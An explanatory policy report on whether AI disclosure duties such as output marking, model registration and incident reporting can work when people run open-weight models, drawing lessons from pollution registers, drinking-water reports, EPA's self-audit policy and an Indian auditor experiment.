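# Can AI provenance and disclosure rules work when noncompliant actors run open models?

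## Disclosure duties, open-weight models and the ways of not complying

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority. Governments often use such mandates when they cannot prescribe the conduct itself, or would rather not. For example, factories report the chemicals they release, banks report the accounts of foreign customers, and ships broadcast their position. A report can be a self-report, made by the regulated party about its own conduct, or a third-party report, made by someone else who knows about that conduct, such as an employer, a bank or a victim. In recent years lawmakers have applied disclosure mandates to artificial intelligence, mostly through three duties.

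The duty to mark output falls mainly on companies that generate images, video, sound or text. They must attach a machine-readable mark showing that the content is AI-generated. Some laws, including those in the European Union and China, also require a label that people can see or hear.

Registration applies to the model or system itself. Its developer or user files details with an authority, in some countries before release. The authority then has a list of models and systems, with a contact for each.

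Under incident reporting rules, a developer or operator must tell an authority when a system has caused serious damage or come close to it. This is meant to alert the authority early enough to warn others.

All three duties assume that an authority can identify whoever is responsible and, if necessary, fine them. This is much less certain once anyone can download a capable model.

### One fake video, made two ways

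Suppose two people each want to generate a video of a mayoral candidate pocketing an envelope of cash. One uses a commercial video service. The company's servers check the description against content rules, run the model, mark the video and keep a log that links the file to the customer's account. The mark may be a watermark, which is a statistical signal in the picture that a detector can read, or signed metadata, which is a cryptographically signed record attached to the file. The other person downloads a model and runs it at home. Nobody checks the description or keeps a log, and the file need not carry a mark unless the downloader wants one. Both people post their videos, which look alike to viewers.

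A trained model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download and run on their own computers. This is a weaker condition than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Open weights are enough to affect disclosure, because whoever runs them chooses the software around them and can delete any filter, marking step or log. That person can also train the model further and publish the result as a derivative, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

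A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers has the same control as any other service, so the model's output can still be marked. The two mayoral videos could come from the same model. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, sells access to its video model H3 through its own servers and also publishes the weights. According to MiniMax's *Q&A About License*, the company can enforce content controls and legal compliance on its own servers, but finds this much harder once other people deploy and modify the weights. It therefore barred users in the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States from using the weights without a separate licence, citing unsettled rules on generated video and, for the United States, copyright litigation.

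In the discussion under that notice, one user pointed out that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading the model, and that only companies will comply, because they have something to lose. Another, who had made an "uncensored" derivative of a rival video model, asked whether doing the same to H3 would be allowed. MiniMax promised to review each applicant's safeguards before granting a licence, yet the person answering questions told one user that applicants get access automatically. In *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, a user called Shinku pointed out that the weights are on Hugging Face, a website for downloading model weights and code that is run by a company in one of the excluded countries.

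### How far behind the downloadable models are

In late 2026 open-weight models are not much worse than commercial ones, so a disclosure rule can't safely ignore them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of AI capability. On December 3, 2026 the open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

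Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. The lag varies by task. On cybersecurity, Barry's October 2026 comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months. The British government's AI safety institute had estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in the summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the lag was about seven months.

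The gap is even smaller for video, the medium of the mayoral example. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) describes a November ranking, based on blind human votes, with at least one open-weight model in the top three for quality. Later that month a Chinese start-up, Sand.ai, released MAGI-2, a model with 480 billion parameters, which topped a ranking for turning still images into video. Sand.ai said it planned to publish the weights as soon as possible, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). A model that size will not fit on a home computer, but anyone can rent a server that holds it. Smaller video models run on a consumer graphics card.

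Good downloadable video models are nonetheless scarce. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a ranking of models that generate video with sound from a written description, had six entries from three companies in late November 2026. MiniMax H3 led with 1159 points, and the third-placed model had 939. On the usual scale for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader to the third-placed model in nearly four comparisons out of five. A rule aimed at the companies that release the best weights would therefore apply to few companies. It would also have to take effect before release, because those companies no longer control the copies afterwards.

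Open models' lag of some months behind closed ones helps some disclosure duties more than others. It makes registers and incident reports on the most capable systems somewhat useful, because only closed developers offer the newest abilities for roughly three to six months, and an authority that hears from them has that long to prepare. The lag helps marking very little, because a faker only needs a video good enough to deceive, and a model that could make one last spring can still do so.

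### Four kinds of defector

A defector, in the sense needed here, is anyone who avoids disclosure, including people who break no law. The word covers four situations.

A covered party may lie. For example, a developer might file the required register entry but leave out a dangerous ability that its own tests found. The authority at least has the developer's name, address and filing, and can check the filing against the facts.

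A covered party may fail to file a required report, as when an operator does not report that its system injured someone. The authority then has no document to check, and it can detect the omission only if it already knows who should have filed or hears of the injury from the victim.

A party may avoid a rule through displacement, which means moving an activity to places, firms or tools that the rule does not cover. For example, an advertising studio that dislikes marks on its videos may replace its commercial service with a downloaded model, or a developer may move to a country without a register. Displacement is often legal. It also distorts the statistics, because the covered sector appears more compliant once the parties least willing to comply have left. MiniMax's territorial licence is a partial example, since it excludes four jurisdictions on paper but people there can still download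 the weights.

Finally, a party may never have been covered. The downloader in the mayoral example may well belong here. EU law places duties on providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and on deployers, who use a system under their own authority. A private person who uses one for a personal, non-professional purpose is not a deployer. (A campaign worker who made the video on the job would be in a different position.)

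These distinctions matter because a remedy for one kind of noncompliance does not work for the others. Audits catch liars but not people who never file. Heavier fines may make silent firms comply but push others to leave. Lawmakers could extend the marking duty to private individuals, but the downloader would then go from uncovered to silent and be no easier to find.

### Three routes from disclosure to conduct

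Disclosure can work by influencing the people who see it. A buyer avoids a product, a neighbour complains about a factory, or a voter discounts a video labelled "AI-generated". The information has to reach people when they are making a decision, in a form they understand, and they need an alternative to choose. Noncompliance does the most damage when disclosure works this way. The voter gets no warning about an unlabelled video made with a downloaded model, and may trust it more than before if labels on other videos have given the impression that fakes are labelled.

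The discloser may also change its conduct in advance. A plant manager who must publish an emissions figure next spring has a reason to lower it this autumn, and measuring emissions can reveal waste that nobody had looked for. A customer who knows that the service marks every file and logs every account may decide not to make the mayoral video. This works even if nobody reads the disclosure, as long as the discloser expects that somebody might. It also mostly holds up when some actors don't comply. If eighty plants out of a hundred reduce their emissions and twenty ignore the rule, the eighty reductions still lower the total, unless production moves to the other twenty.

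In the remaining route, authorities use the record themselves. Inspectors use it to decide where to go first, prosecutors use it to charge a company with a false filing when the underlying offence would be hard to prove, and officials use it to learn what the next rule should say. An incomplete record can still serve these purposes. It can even help with activity outside its scope, because an incident report about a commercial model may describe a fault that open-weight models share. But an authority that treats the record as complete will send its inspectors to the firms that reported honestly.

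### The unravelling argument

According to a well-known argument in economics, a disclosure mandate should often be unnecessary, because others will infer that a party that stays silent has something to hide. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

Five people are selling used cars worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. Each seller knows their car's value and can prove it for free by showing an inspection certificate that nobody can forge. Buyers know the five values and know that every seller has a certificate, but they cannot tell the cars apart by looking. Because buyers compete, a car whose certificate is not shown sells for the average value of all such cars.

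If no seller shows a certificate, every car sells for $3,000. The owner of the $5,000 car would lose $2,000 at that price, so she shows her certificate. Buyers then know that the best car is not among the remaining cars, so the price of those falls to $2,500, and the process repeats.

| Values of the cars whose sellers are silent | Price of a silent car | Best silent seller's gain from disclosing |
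|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 to $4,000 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 to $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 and $2,000 | $1,500 | $500 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | none |

At the end only the owner of the worst car might say nothing, and buyers correctly infer that a silent seller has the worst car. The rounds just make the argument easier to follow; sensible sellers and buyers would foresee the outcome at once. With any number of cars, a group of silent sellers whose cars differ in value cannot last, because the best car is worth more than the group's average and its owner gains by speaking up.

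The argument assumes that sellers may stay silent but cannot lie, that disclosure costs little or nothing, that buyers notice silence and assume the worst, and that buyers know every seller has a certificate to show. Ronald Dye worked out in 1985 what happens when the last assumption fails. Suppose the example instead has ten sellers, two at each value, with only one in each pair holding a certificate, and buyers cannot tell which sellers have one. The five sellers without certificates have to stay silent, and the owners of the certified $1,000 and $2,000 cars can now pass as two more of them. The seven cars sold without disclosure are worth $18,000 in total, or about $2,571 each, so both owners do better by staying silent and unravelling stops partway. The owner of the certified $3,000 car still prefers to disclose. Honest sellers with good cars but no certificates lose money, since even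 the uncertified $5,000 car sells for $2,571.

The viewer of an unmarked video is in the same position as those buyers. The video may be a phone recording, whose maker had no AI use to disclose and whose phone attached no signed record. It may have come from a commercial service and lost its mark on the way. Or it may be a fake made by someone who downloaded an open model. As long as a great deal of genuine footage carries no proof of origin, viewers cannot conclude that an unmarked video is fake, and a faker loses little by leaving the mark off. Other assumptions are shaky too, since a determined person may remove or forge a mark and many viewers never look for one. A legal mandate can partly compensate by punishing nondisclosure directly, but the authority then has the same problem as the buyers, because it must work out who had something to disclose.

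### What to ask of a disclosure rule

Regulators of pollution, banking and fisheries have dealt with parties that lied, kept quiet, left the regulated system or were never in it, and researchers have measured some of the results. Whether this experience carries over to AI depends on four facts about each rule. The first is how much of the activity it covered, measured in tonnes, deposits or videos rather than in firms that signed up. The second is whether it changed conduct or only the reports about it, compared with what would have happened anyway. The third is what the defectors did, and whether the rule created more of them by driving activity elsewhere. The fourth is how they were found, whether through their own admissions, a third-party report, an inspection or an instrument that works without their cooperation.

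## Pollution registers that publish what plants report

Much of the evidence on whether publicity restrains polluters comes from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register of the toxic chemicals that American industrial plants release or send away as waste. Congress created it in 1986, less than two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires plants to report their releases and waste transfers but does not limit them. If the register reduces pollution, it does so because people react to the published figures or because managers expect them to.

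### Who has to report, and how plants arrive at a figure

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the register. According to EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting*, a facility must report if its workforce, industry and use of a chemical all meet the criteria. It must have at least ten full-time employees or their equivalent, which EPA counts as 20,000 hours of work a year. The industries include manufacturing, mining and power generation from coal or oil. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds made or processed in a year, or 10,000 pounds used in some other way, such as cleaning machinery. Thresholds for persistent poisons such as mercury are far lower.

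These quantities refer to how much of each chemical a plant handles, not how much it releases. A factory that processes 30,000 pounds of a solvent must report even if it loses almost none of it, while a workshop that cleans parts with 9,000 pounds does not have to report even if it lets all of it evaporate.

Facilities must submit reports for the previous calendar year by July 1, and EPA then makes them public, according to EPA's *Reporting for TRI Facilities*. Some facilities can instead file a simpler, less detailed form certifying that they need not file the long one, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In December 2006, EPA let more facilities use the simpler form to reduce their paperwork, but Congress reversed that change in 2009.

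Plants do not have to install monitors. Many estimate their releases with emission factors from EPA, which give the typical release for a given amount of activity. A National Academies report describes another method, in which the plant subtracts the quantity of a chemical in its products from the quantity it bought. With this method, a small error in either quantity can cause a large error in the reported release. Suppose a plant buys 100,000 pounds, calculates that 95,000 left in its products, and reports a release of 5,000. If the products contained 1% less than calculated, the true release was 5,950 pounds, 19% more than reported.

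A plant that files nothing risks a fine. The 1986 law allowed up to $25,000 per violation for each day it continued, and inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum above $70,000. Citizens can also sue over missing reports, although the Supreme Court weakened that threat in *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). A Chicago manufacturer had filed nothing since the register began, but it filed all its overdue reports after an environmental group gave notice of a lawsuit. The Court dismissed the case because nothing the group asked for would remedy a violation that was already over.

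EPA checks the reports it receives, as its *TRI Data Quality Program Information* describes, but these checks cannot find plants that never file. Minnesota once ran a campaign to find them. Brehm and Hamilton examined that campaign in 1996 and found that it uncovered many firms that had not reported, but that these tended to be small polluters, so adding them hardly changed the total. The register had therefore captured most of the pollution, even though compliance was poor when measured by the number of firms.

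### What happened after the first publication

EPA released the first figures in June 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) examined whether journalists and investors learned anything new from them. Newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about a company's pollution if it had higher figures for measures such as air emissions or waste shipments. On the day of the release, companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value relative to what the overall market's movement would predict.

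Investors therefore learned something from the figures that they thought was bad for profits. They may have expected lawsuits, stricter regulation or angry customers, but a one-day price change doesn't show which, or whether any plant became cleaner.

Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information As Regulation* that the firms whose share prices fell most on the day the emissions data were published later reduced their emissions more than other firms in the same industry. This is consistent with managers responding to shareholders, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. The firms that surprised investors most may also have had the most waste that was cheap to eliminate, or an unusually bad first year. The firms also reported the emissions figures themselves.

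Reported releases across the register fell by roughly 40% between 1988 and 1999, but nobody can credit all of that to publicity, because other rules were changing too. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* notes that the case for the register had rested mainly on studies of share prices, and examines petroleum refineries plant by plant to see whether disclosure caused their releases to fall. Refineries were also subject to ordinary air pollution law, and equipment installed to meet one limit can capture other chemicals as well.

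### Why reported releases fell faster than pollution

Some of the fall in reported pollution came from plants that no longer had to report. A plant might use 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent one year, release 6,000 of them and report this. The next year it might use 9,900 pounds and release 5,650. It has cut its pollution by only 350 pounds, but its use is now under the 10,000-pound threshold, so it no longer has to file. If it stops filing, the register's total falls by 6,000 pounds.

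Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that reporting thresholds could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. Under the state's own Toxics Use Reduction Act, plants report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, so a researcher can see how near they are to the threshold. A plant may fall below it without hiding anything, because it cut its use of a chemical for good reasons or lost a customer. But managers also have a reason to aim just below the threshold, and they can do so lawfully, for instance by replacing part of one solvent with a similar one and keeping both under the limit.

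Plants that did file may have filed wrong figures. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with concentrations at EPA's pollution monitors. The large drops that firms reported did not always appear in the monitor readings. Monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and businesses too small to report, so a mismatch in one place doesn't prove that a nearby plant lied.

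They therefore looked at the numbers themselves. In many sets of figures that range from small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share beginning with digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. For example, a quantity growing at a steady percentage rate has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but grow by only a ninth to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so its first digit is 1 for much longer than it is 9. People who guess or invent figures seldom reproduce this pattern.

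De Marchi and Hamilton expected that if the monitor readings for a chemical had mostly low first digits, the plants' reports would too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern. Both chemicals are heavily regulated, which gives plants more reason to misreport them. The mismatch suggests that the reports were least reliable where accurate figures might have harmed the plants most. However, the test can't identify the plants responsible, and heavy rounding could also distort the digits.

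### Violation reports in the post

Drinking water is a different test of disclosure, because suppliers must report to their own customers. The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act require American water suppliers to issue an annual report listing contaminant levels and any violations of drinking water rules. Suppliers serving 10,000 people or more must send it to customers directly. Smaller ones can often use cheaper methods, such as printing it in a newspaper.

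Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports, reduced total violations by 30% to 44% as a result. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, notes that severe health violations fell even more, by 40% to 57%.

A household that reads about bacteria in its tap water can't switch to another water company, but it can complain, and in many towns the supplier is part of a local government whose leaders face elections. Managers may have acted before anyone complained, since a letter to every household is hard to play down.

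National data are weaker evidence that the letter itself made the difference. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) found robust effects from the basic duty to disclose, but found an additional effect from mailing reports or posting them online in only some of their statistical models. The violation counts are also in doubt, because GAO reported in 2011 that states had misreported or failed to pass on about a quarter of the health violations that EPA's auditors found in a sample of states. A fall in recorded violations therefore probably, but not certainly, means that less water is unsafe.

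### Greenhouse gases and the plants below the line

EPA also runs the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which has covered emissions since 2010. Facilities that emit at least 25,000 metric tons a year must report, and EPA publishes their figures on a searchable map. About 8,000 facilities report, and together they emit roughly half of the country's greenhouse gases. Leaving the program is harder than leaving TRI. A facility whose emissions fall below 25,000 tons must keep reporting until they have stayed below that level for five years, or below 15,000 tons for three.

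Researchers usually cannot see what exempt plants emit, because those plants file no reports. Power plants are an exception, because the government already collected carbon dioxide figures for all of them. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, used the figures from 2004 to 2018 for about 2,000 plants burning coal, oil or gas. They compared the change in carbon dioxide per unit of electricity at plants in the programme with the change at plants outside it.

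The reporting plants reduced their emission rates by 7% relative to the others, or about 130 pounds per megawatt-hour. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions of 4% to 10%. The smallest came when the researchers calculated emissions from fuel use instead of using the plants' own reports. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to greater visibility, because the older figures had also been public but were hard to find and compare.

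Cheap natural gas may have caused part of it. Gas prices fell over the same years, and coal and oil plants in the programme were more likely than those outside it to switch their main fuel. Yang and colleagues reply that cheap gas should not affect plants just above 25,000 tons differently from plants just below. However, their main comparison includes plants of every size, and a large coal plant may have had better reasons than a small one to switch, even without the programme.

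Their more troubling result concerns companies that own both reporting and exempt plants. Averaged over all of a company's plants, emission rates did not fall. At the exempt plants, they rose by about 28% to 74% relative to the exempt plants of companies with nothing to report. (The paper gives these increases as 25% and 56%, which are differences in logarithms.) Yang and colleagues conclude that companies shifted emissions to plants whose figures would not appear on the map. A company could do this by burning more oil at a small exempt plant while switching its large reporting plant from coal to gas. They report both the 7% cut and the shifting again in the version published in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*.

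Some emissions probably moved to exempt plants, but those plants were too small to absorb everything the reporting plants cut. At the average output and emission rate in the sample, a power plant emits about 1.2 million tons a year, and 7% of that is about 85,000 tons. An exempt plant must emit less than 25,000 tons in total. The average company in the study owned about four reporting plants and fewer than two exempt ones.

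The lack of a company-wide reduction may be due more to limited data. In 93% of the company observations, the company owned at least one reporting plant, so only about fifty observations of companies without one were available for comparison. The rise at exempt plants could also have exaggerated the 7% figure, because those plants were part of the comparison group. When Yang and colleagues removed them, the reduction was still 6.4%. Most likely, the programme did make reporting plants cleaner, but companies offset part of the gain by polluting more at exempt plants.

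Studies of other industries find effects of similar size. Tomar (2019), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, estimated that industrial facilities reduced emissions by 7.9% after their figures became public. Having to measure emissions seemed to make no difference until the figures were published and managers could compare their plants with competitors'. Concern about future climate laws appears to have motivated the managers. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found less encouraging results. Companies in the programme improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) more than other companies did, but not their absolute emissions. A growing company can improve its carbon intensity without reducing its absolute emissions, which determine its effect on the atmosphere.

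In the newest study, a July 2026 conference paper titled *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, Tan, Luo and Su examined mandates in 45 countries and found that emission intensity fell by 7.5%. Emissions in companies' supply chains also fell, which they take as a sign that companies were not just shifting their emissions to suppliers. That would be a shift between companies, though, whereas the shift Yang and colleagues found was between plants of the same company.

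### The American programme under threat of repeal

The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program may not last. In September 2025 EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 categories of emitters and for local gas distribution, and to suspend it until 2034 for the rest of the oil and gas industry (EPA 2025). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond noted in *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* that emitters must still report until EPA issues a final rule.

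In February 2026, EPA moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March 31 to October 30 (*Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). It left the rest of the proposal to later decisions, and the repeal was still pending in August.

Many oil and gas companies were willing to report their emissions publicly as long as the estimates stayed low. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, reports that they publicly asked EPA to keep the programme while lobbying to weaken a new method for calculating methane emissions. One consultant predicted that the method would multiply some companies' reported methane by four to ten; another expected a rise of about 16%. At a trade meeting in 2023, an energy analyst called the change a "major PR headache" and wondered how companies would explain the figures to investors.

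By September 2026 EPA was preparing to take the programme's data offline, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists article *EDGI Spares Soon-Hidden Climate Data* (2026). Researchers at the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI) had saved a copy. The copy preserves past figures, but nobody outside government can compel plants to report new ones.

### Which polluters had an audience to fear

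Comparing plants by owner gives some idea of whose reaction mattered to managers. In the power plant study, plants owned by companies listed on the stock market reduced their emission rates by 9.9%, and plants with private or government owners by 6%. That gap could be due to chance, but the extra reduction of about 11% at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, was statistically significant. Shareholders of such companies can look up a plant's emissions and sell their shares. The 6% reduction at plants with private or government owners means that these shareholders were not the only audience, and Tomar's results suggest that managers were also watching their competitors and lawmakers.

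Local newspapers mattered as well. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) studied 25,523 plants in the TRI from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions and tended to emit less. A privately owned plant far from any newsroom files the same form, but its owners have little to fear from the disclosure. The register publishes no figures for plants below the reporting threshold, and companies with plants on both sides of it appear to have taken advantage of this.

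These registers show that published self-reports reduce pollution when two conditions hold. The reports name the polluter and reach people who can penalise it, such as investors, voters or neighbours with access to a newspaper, and the polluter cannot easily move the pollution to a plant those people never see.

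## Audits and reduced penalties for self-reporting

Publicity has little effect on a plant whose owners don't need to worry about how others will react. An authority can still give the owners a reason to admit an offence by setting a lower fine for offenders who come forward than for those caught by inspectors. It can also send someone to check what the plant reports, or collect the same facts from people who do business with it.

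### How large the discount should be

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much an authority should fine people who report their own violations. Suppose a factory manager is deciding whether to dump waste illegally. Inspectors catch a dumper with probability p, and the fine is F. A manager who dumps and keeps quiet expects to pay pF on average, which is $100,000 if the fine is $1,000,000 and p is 0.1. If the authority offers a fine of $99,000 to anyone who confesses before an inspection, a manager who dumps and cares only about the average cost will confess.

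The offer hardly weakens deterrence, even though a dumper who confesses pays less than a tenth of the full fine. Before the offer, dumping was profitable if it saved the factory more than $100,000. Now it is profitable if it saves more than $99,000. In general, with a reduced fine r, dumping is profitable when the saving exceeds the smaller of r and pF. An authority that sets r just under pF therefore changes almost no manager's decision about whether to dump.

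Offering a reduced penalty for confessing lowers the cost of enforcement. Say there are 1,000 factories, 200 of them dump waste, and an inspection costs $5,000. Without the offer, inspectors visit 100 factories at random, which costs $500,000, and catch about 20 dumpers. With the offer, all 200 dumpers confess, and inspectors need to visit only a tenth of the other 800, which costs $400,000. Fines bring in about $20 million either way. Kaplow and Shavell prove that an authority can save money this way whatever fine and inspection rate it started with, as long as it inspected at all. An early confession may also let someone clean up the waste before it spreads.

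The 80 remaining inspections will find nothing, because everyone who dumped has already confessed. They are still necessary, because if the authority cancels them to save money, p falls to zero and nobody has a reason to confess next year.

### When detection is unlikely

If p is 0.001 instead of 0.1, staying silent costs $1,000 on average, and no manager will pay $99,000 to avoid that. Even a reduced fine of $999 might not persuade a manager to confess, because the other costs of confessing, such as lawyers' fees and lawsuits from neighbours, may exceed $1,000 on their own. The table shows the highest reduced fine at which a manager would still confess, first without these other costs and then with $20,000 of them.

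| Probability of detection | Average cost of silence | Highest reduced fine, no other costs | Highest reduced fine, $20,000 of other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $100,000 | just under $100,000 | just under $80,000 |
| 0.03 | $30,000 | just under $30,000 | just under $10,000 |
| 0.001 | $1,000 | just under $1,000 | none |

In the bottom right case, even a full pardon is not enough, and the authority would have to pay the offender more than $19,000 to come forward. It could instead raise the fine for silence, but the fine would have to be $100 million to bring the average cost of silence back to $100,000, and Kaplow and Shavell assume that no fine can exceed what the offender owns. In this case, deterrence also fails with or without the offer, because a manager who expects to lose $1,000 will dump whenever dumping saves more than that.

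Offenders also differ in how easily inspectors can catch them. Suppose one factory is beside a main road, with a p of 0.1, and another is deep in a forest, with a p of 0.001. If the reduced fine were $99,000, only the roadside factory would confess. A reduced fine of $999 might lead both to confess, but then the roadside factory would profit from dumping whenever it saved more than $999, and the authority would lose nearly all its deterrence there. The authority may do better to let the forest factory stay silent. The offenders who confess are therefore mostly those whom inspectors had a fair chance of catching anyway. Kaplow and Shavell list a low chance of detection among the reasons real offenders keep quiet. Others underestimate the risk or don't know that they have broken a rule, and actual discounts are often too small.

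Even successful confessions can cost the authority more than they save. Suppose it spends $500 to process each confession and collect the fine. When p is 0.1, a confession saves an average of $500 in inspection costs and adds $450 in processing costs, since the authority would have processed one offender in ten anyway. When p is 0.001, a confession saves $5 in inspection costs and adds almost $500 in processing costs.

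### EPA's offer to companies that report themselves

EPA has offered American companies reduced penalties for self-reporting since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, as Stafford explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the agency reduces or waives civil penalties for violations that a facility finds through a documented self-audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days. The version issued in 2000 has nine conditions. EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that meet them, according to a law-firm note, *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025). EPA has separate versions for businesses with 100 or fewer employees and for new owners of plants with old violations. The idea has spread beyond pollution. In March 2026 the US Justice Department adopted a single policy for almost all its corporate cases that rewards companies for disclosing their own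 misconduct, as the law firm Benesch notes in *DOJ Announces First Healthcare Fraud Declination* (2026).

More than 10,000 companies and other organisations have used the Audit Policy to disclose violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to the National Law Review. About 55% of the violations fall under the law behind the Toxics Release Inventory, so a typical disclosure concerns a missing or late form rather than a release of pollution.

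The way EPA calculates penalties helps explain this. One part of a penalty reflects how serious the violation was, and another takes back what the company gained by not complying. The Audit Policy can waive all of the first part, but EPA may still collect the gain, so the discount is better for paperwork violations than for expensive pollution. A plant that saved $2,000 of staff time by not filing a form might owe another $60,000 for the violation's seriousness. If it confesses, it pays at most $2,000. If it stays silent and p is 0.1, it expects to pay $6,200. A plant that saved $1,000,000 by not installing a filter might owe another $500,000 for seriousness. Confessing may cost it $1,000,000, and it must also fix the problem, while silence at the same p costs $150,000 on average.

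Researchers disagree about whether inspections lead companies to report their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Both results fit Kaplow and Shavell's argument, because a recent inspection raises a manager's estimate of the chance of being caught, and immunity reduces the penalty for confessing.

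*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (*Criminology*, 2006) compared all 551 companies that used the policy over two years with 551 others, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased its use. However, the comparison companies all had violations that had been discovered, probably through inspections in many cases. Their inspection rate would therefore be high from the start, making any effect of inspections on disclosure hard to see. Two other results are easier to accept. Large companies used the policy more than small ones did, and they mostly used it for violations of reporting rules rather than for serious emissions or permit violations.

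Self-reporting might also help regulators predict a company's future conduct. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted enforcement away from them. A 2008 version of the study divided facilities by their past record under the Clean Air Act. Those with clean records had fewer accidents and other abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and regulators rewarded them with what the paper calls an "inspection holiday". Those with bad records didn't improve significantly, and regulators didn't significantly relax their scrutiny. Among 178 facilities in the chemical industry, later emissions followed similar trends whether or not a facility had used the policy, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of reductions.

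Facilities chose whether to disclose, so disclosure may have been a sign that managers were already improving rather than the cause of the improvement. Inspectors can use disclosure to decide which plants to visit in either case, but these results don't support legislators' hopes that reduced penalties will reform the worst plants.

### Auditors whom the plant pays

Inspections are expensive, and many governments instead require companies to hire private auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The experiment tested whether private auditors tell the truth, and whether plants pollute less when auditors do.

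Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certification, and it could close a plant that submitted no audit and cut off its water and electricity.

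Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the measurements at a typical textile plant should have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. An auditor who wrote a favourable report without visiting a laboratory could charge less and was more likely to be rehired the next year. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and barely read them.

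The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
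- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The experiment calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

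These changes were meant to reinforce each other. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money without auditing more carefully. A reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients if auditors had been back-checked but not randomly assigned. The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began.

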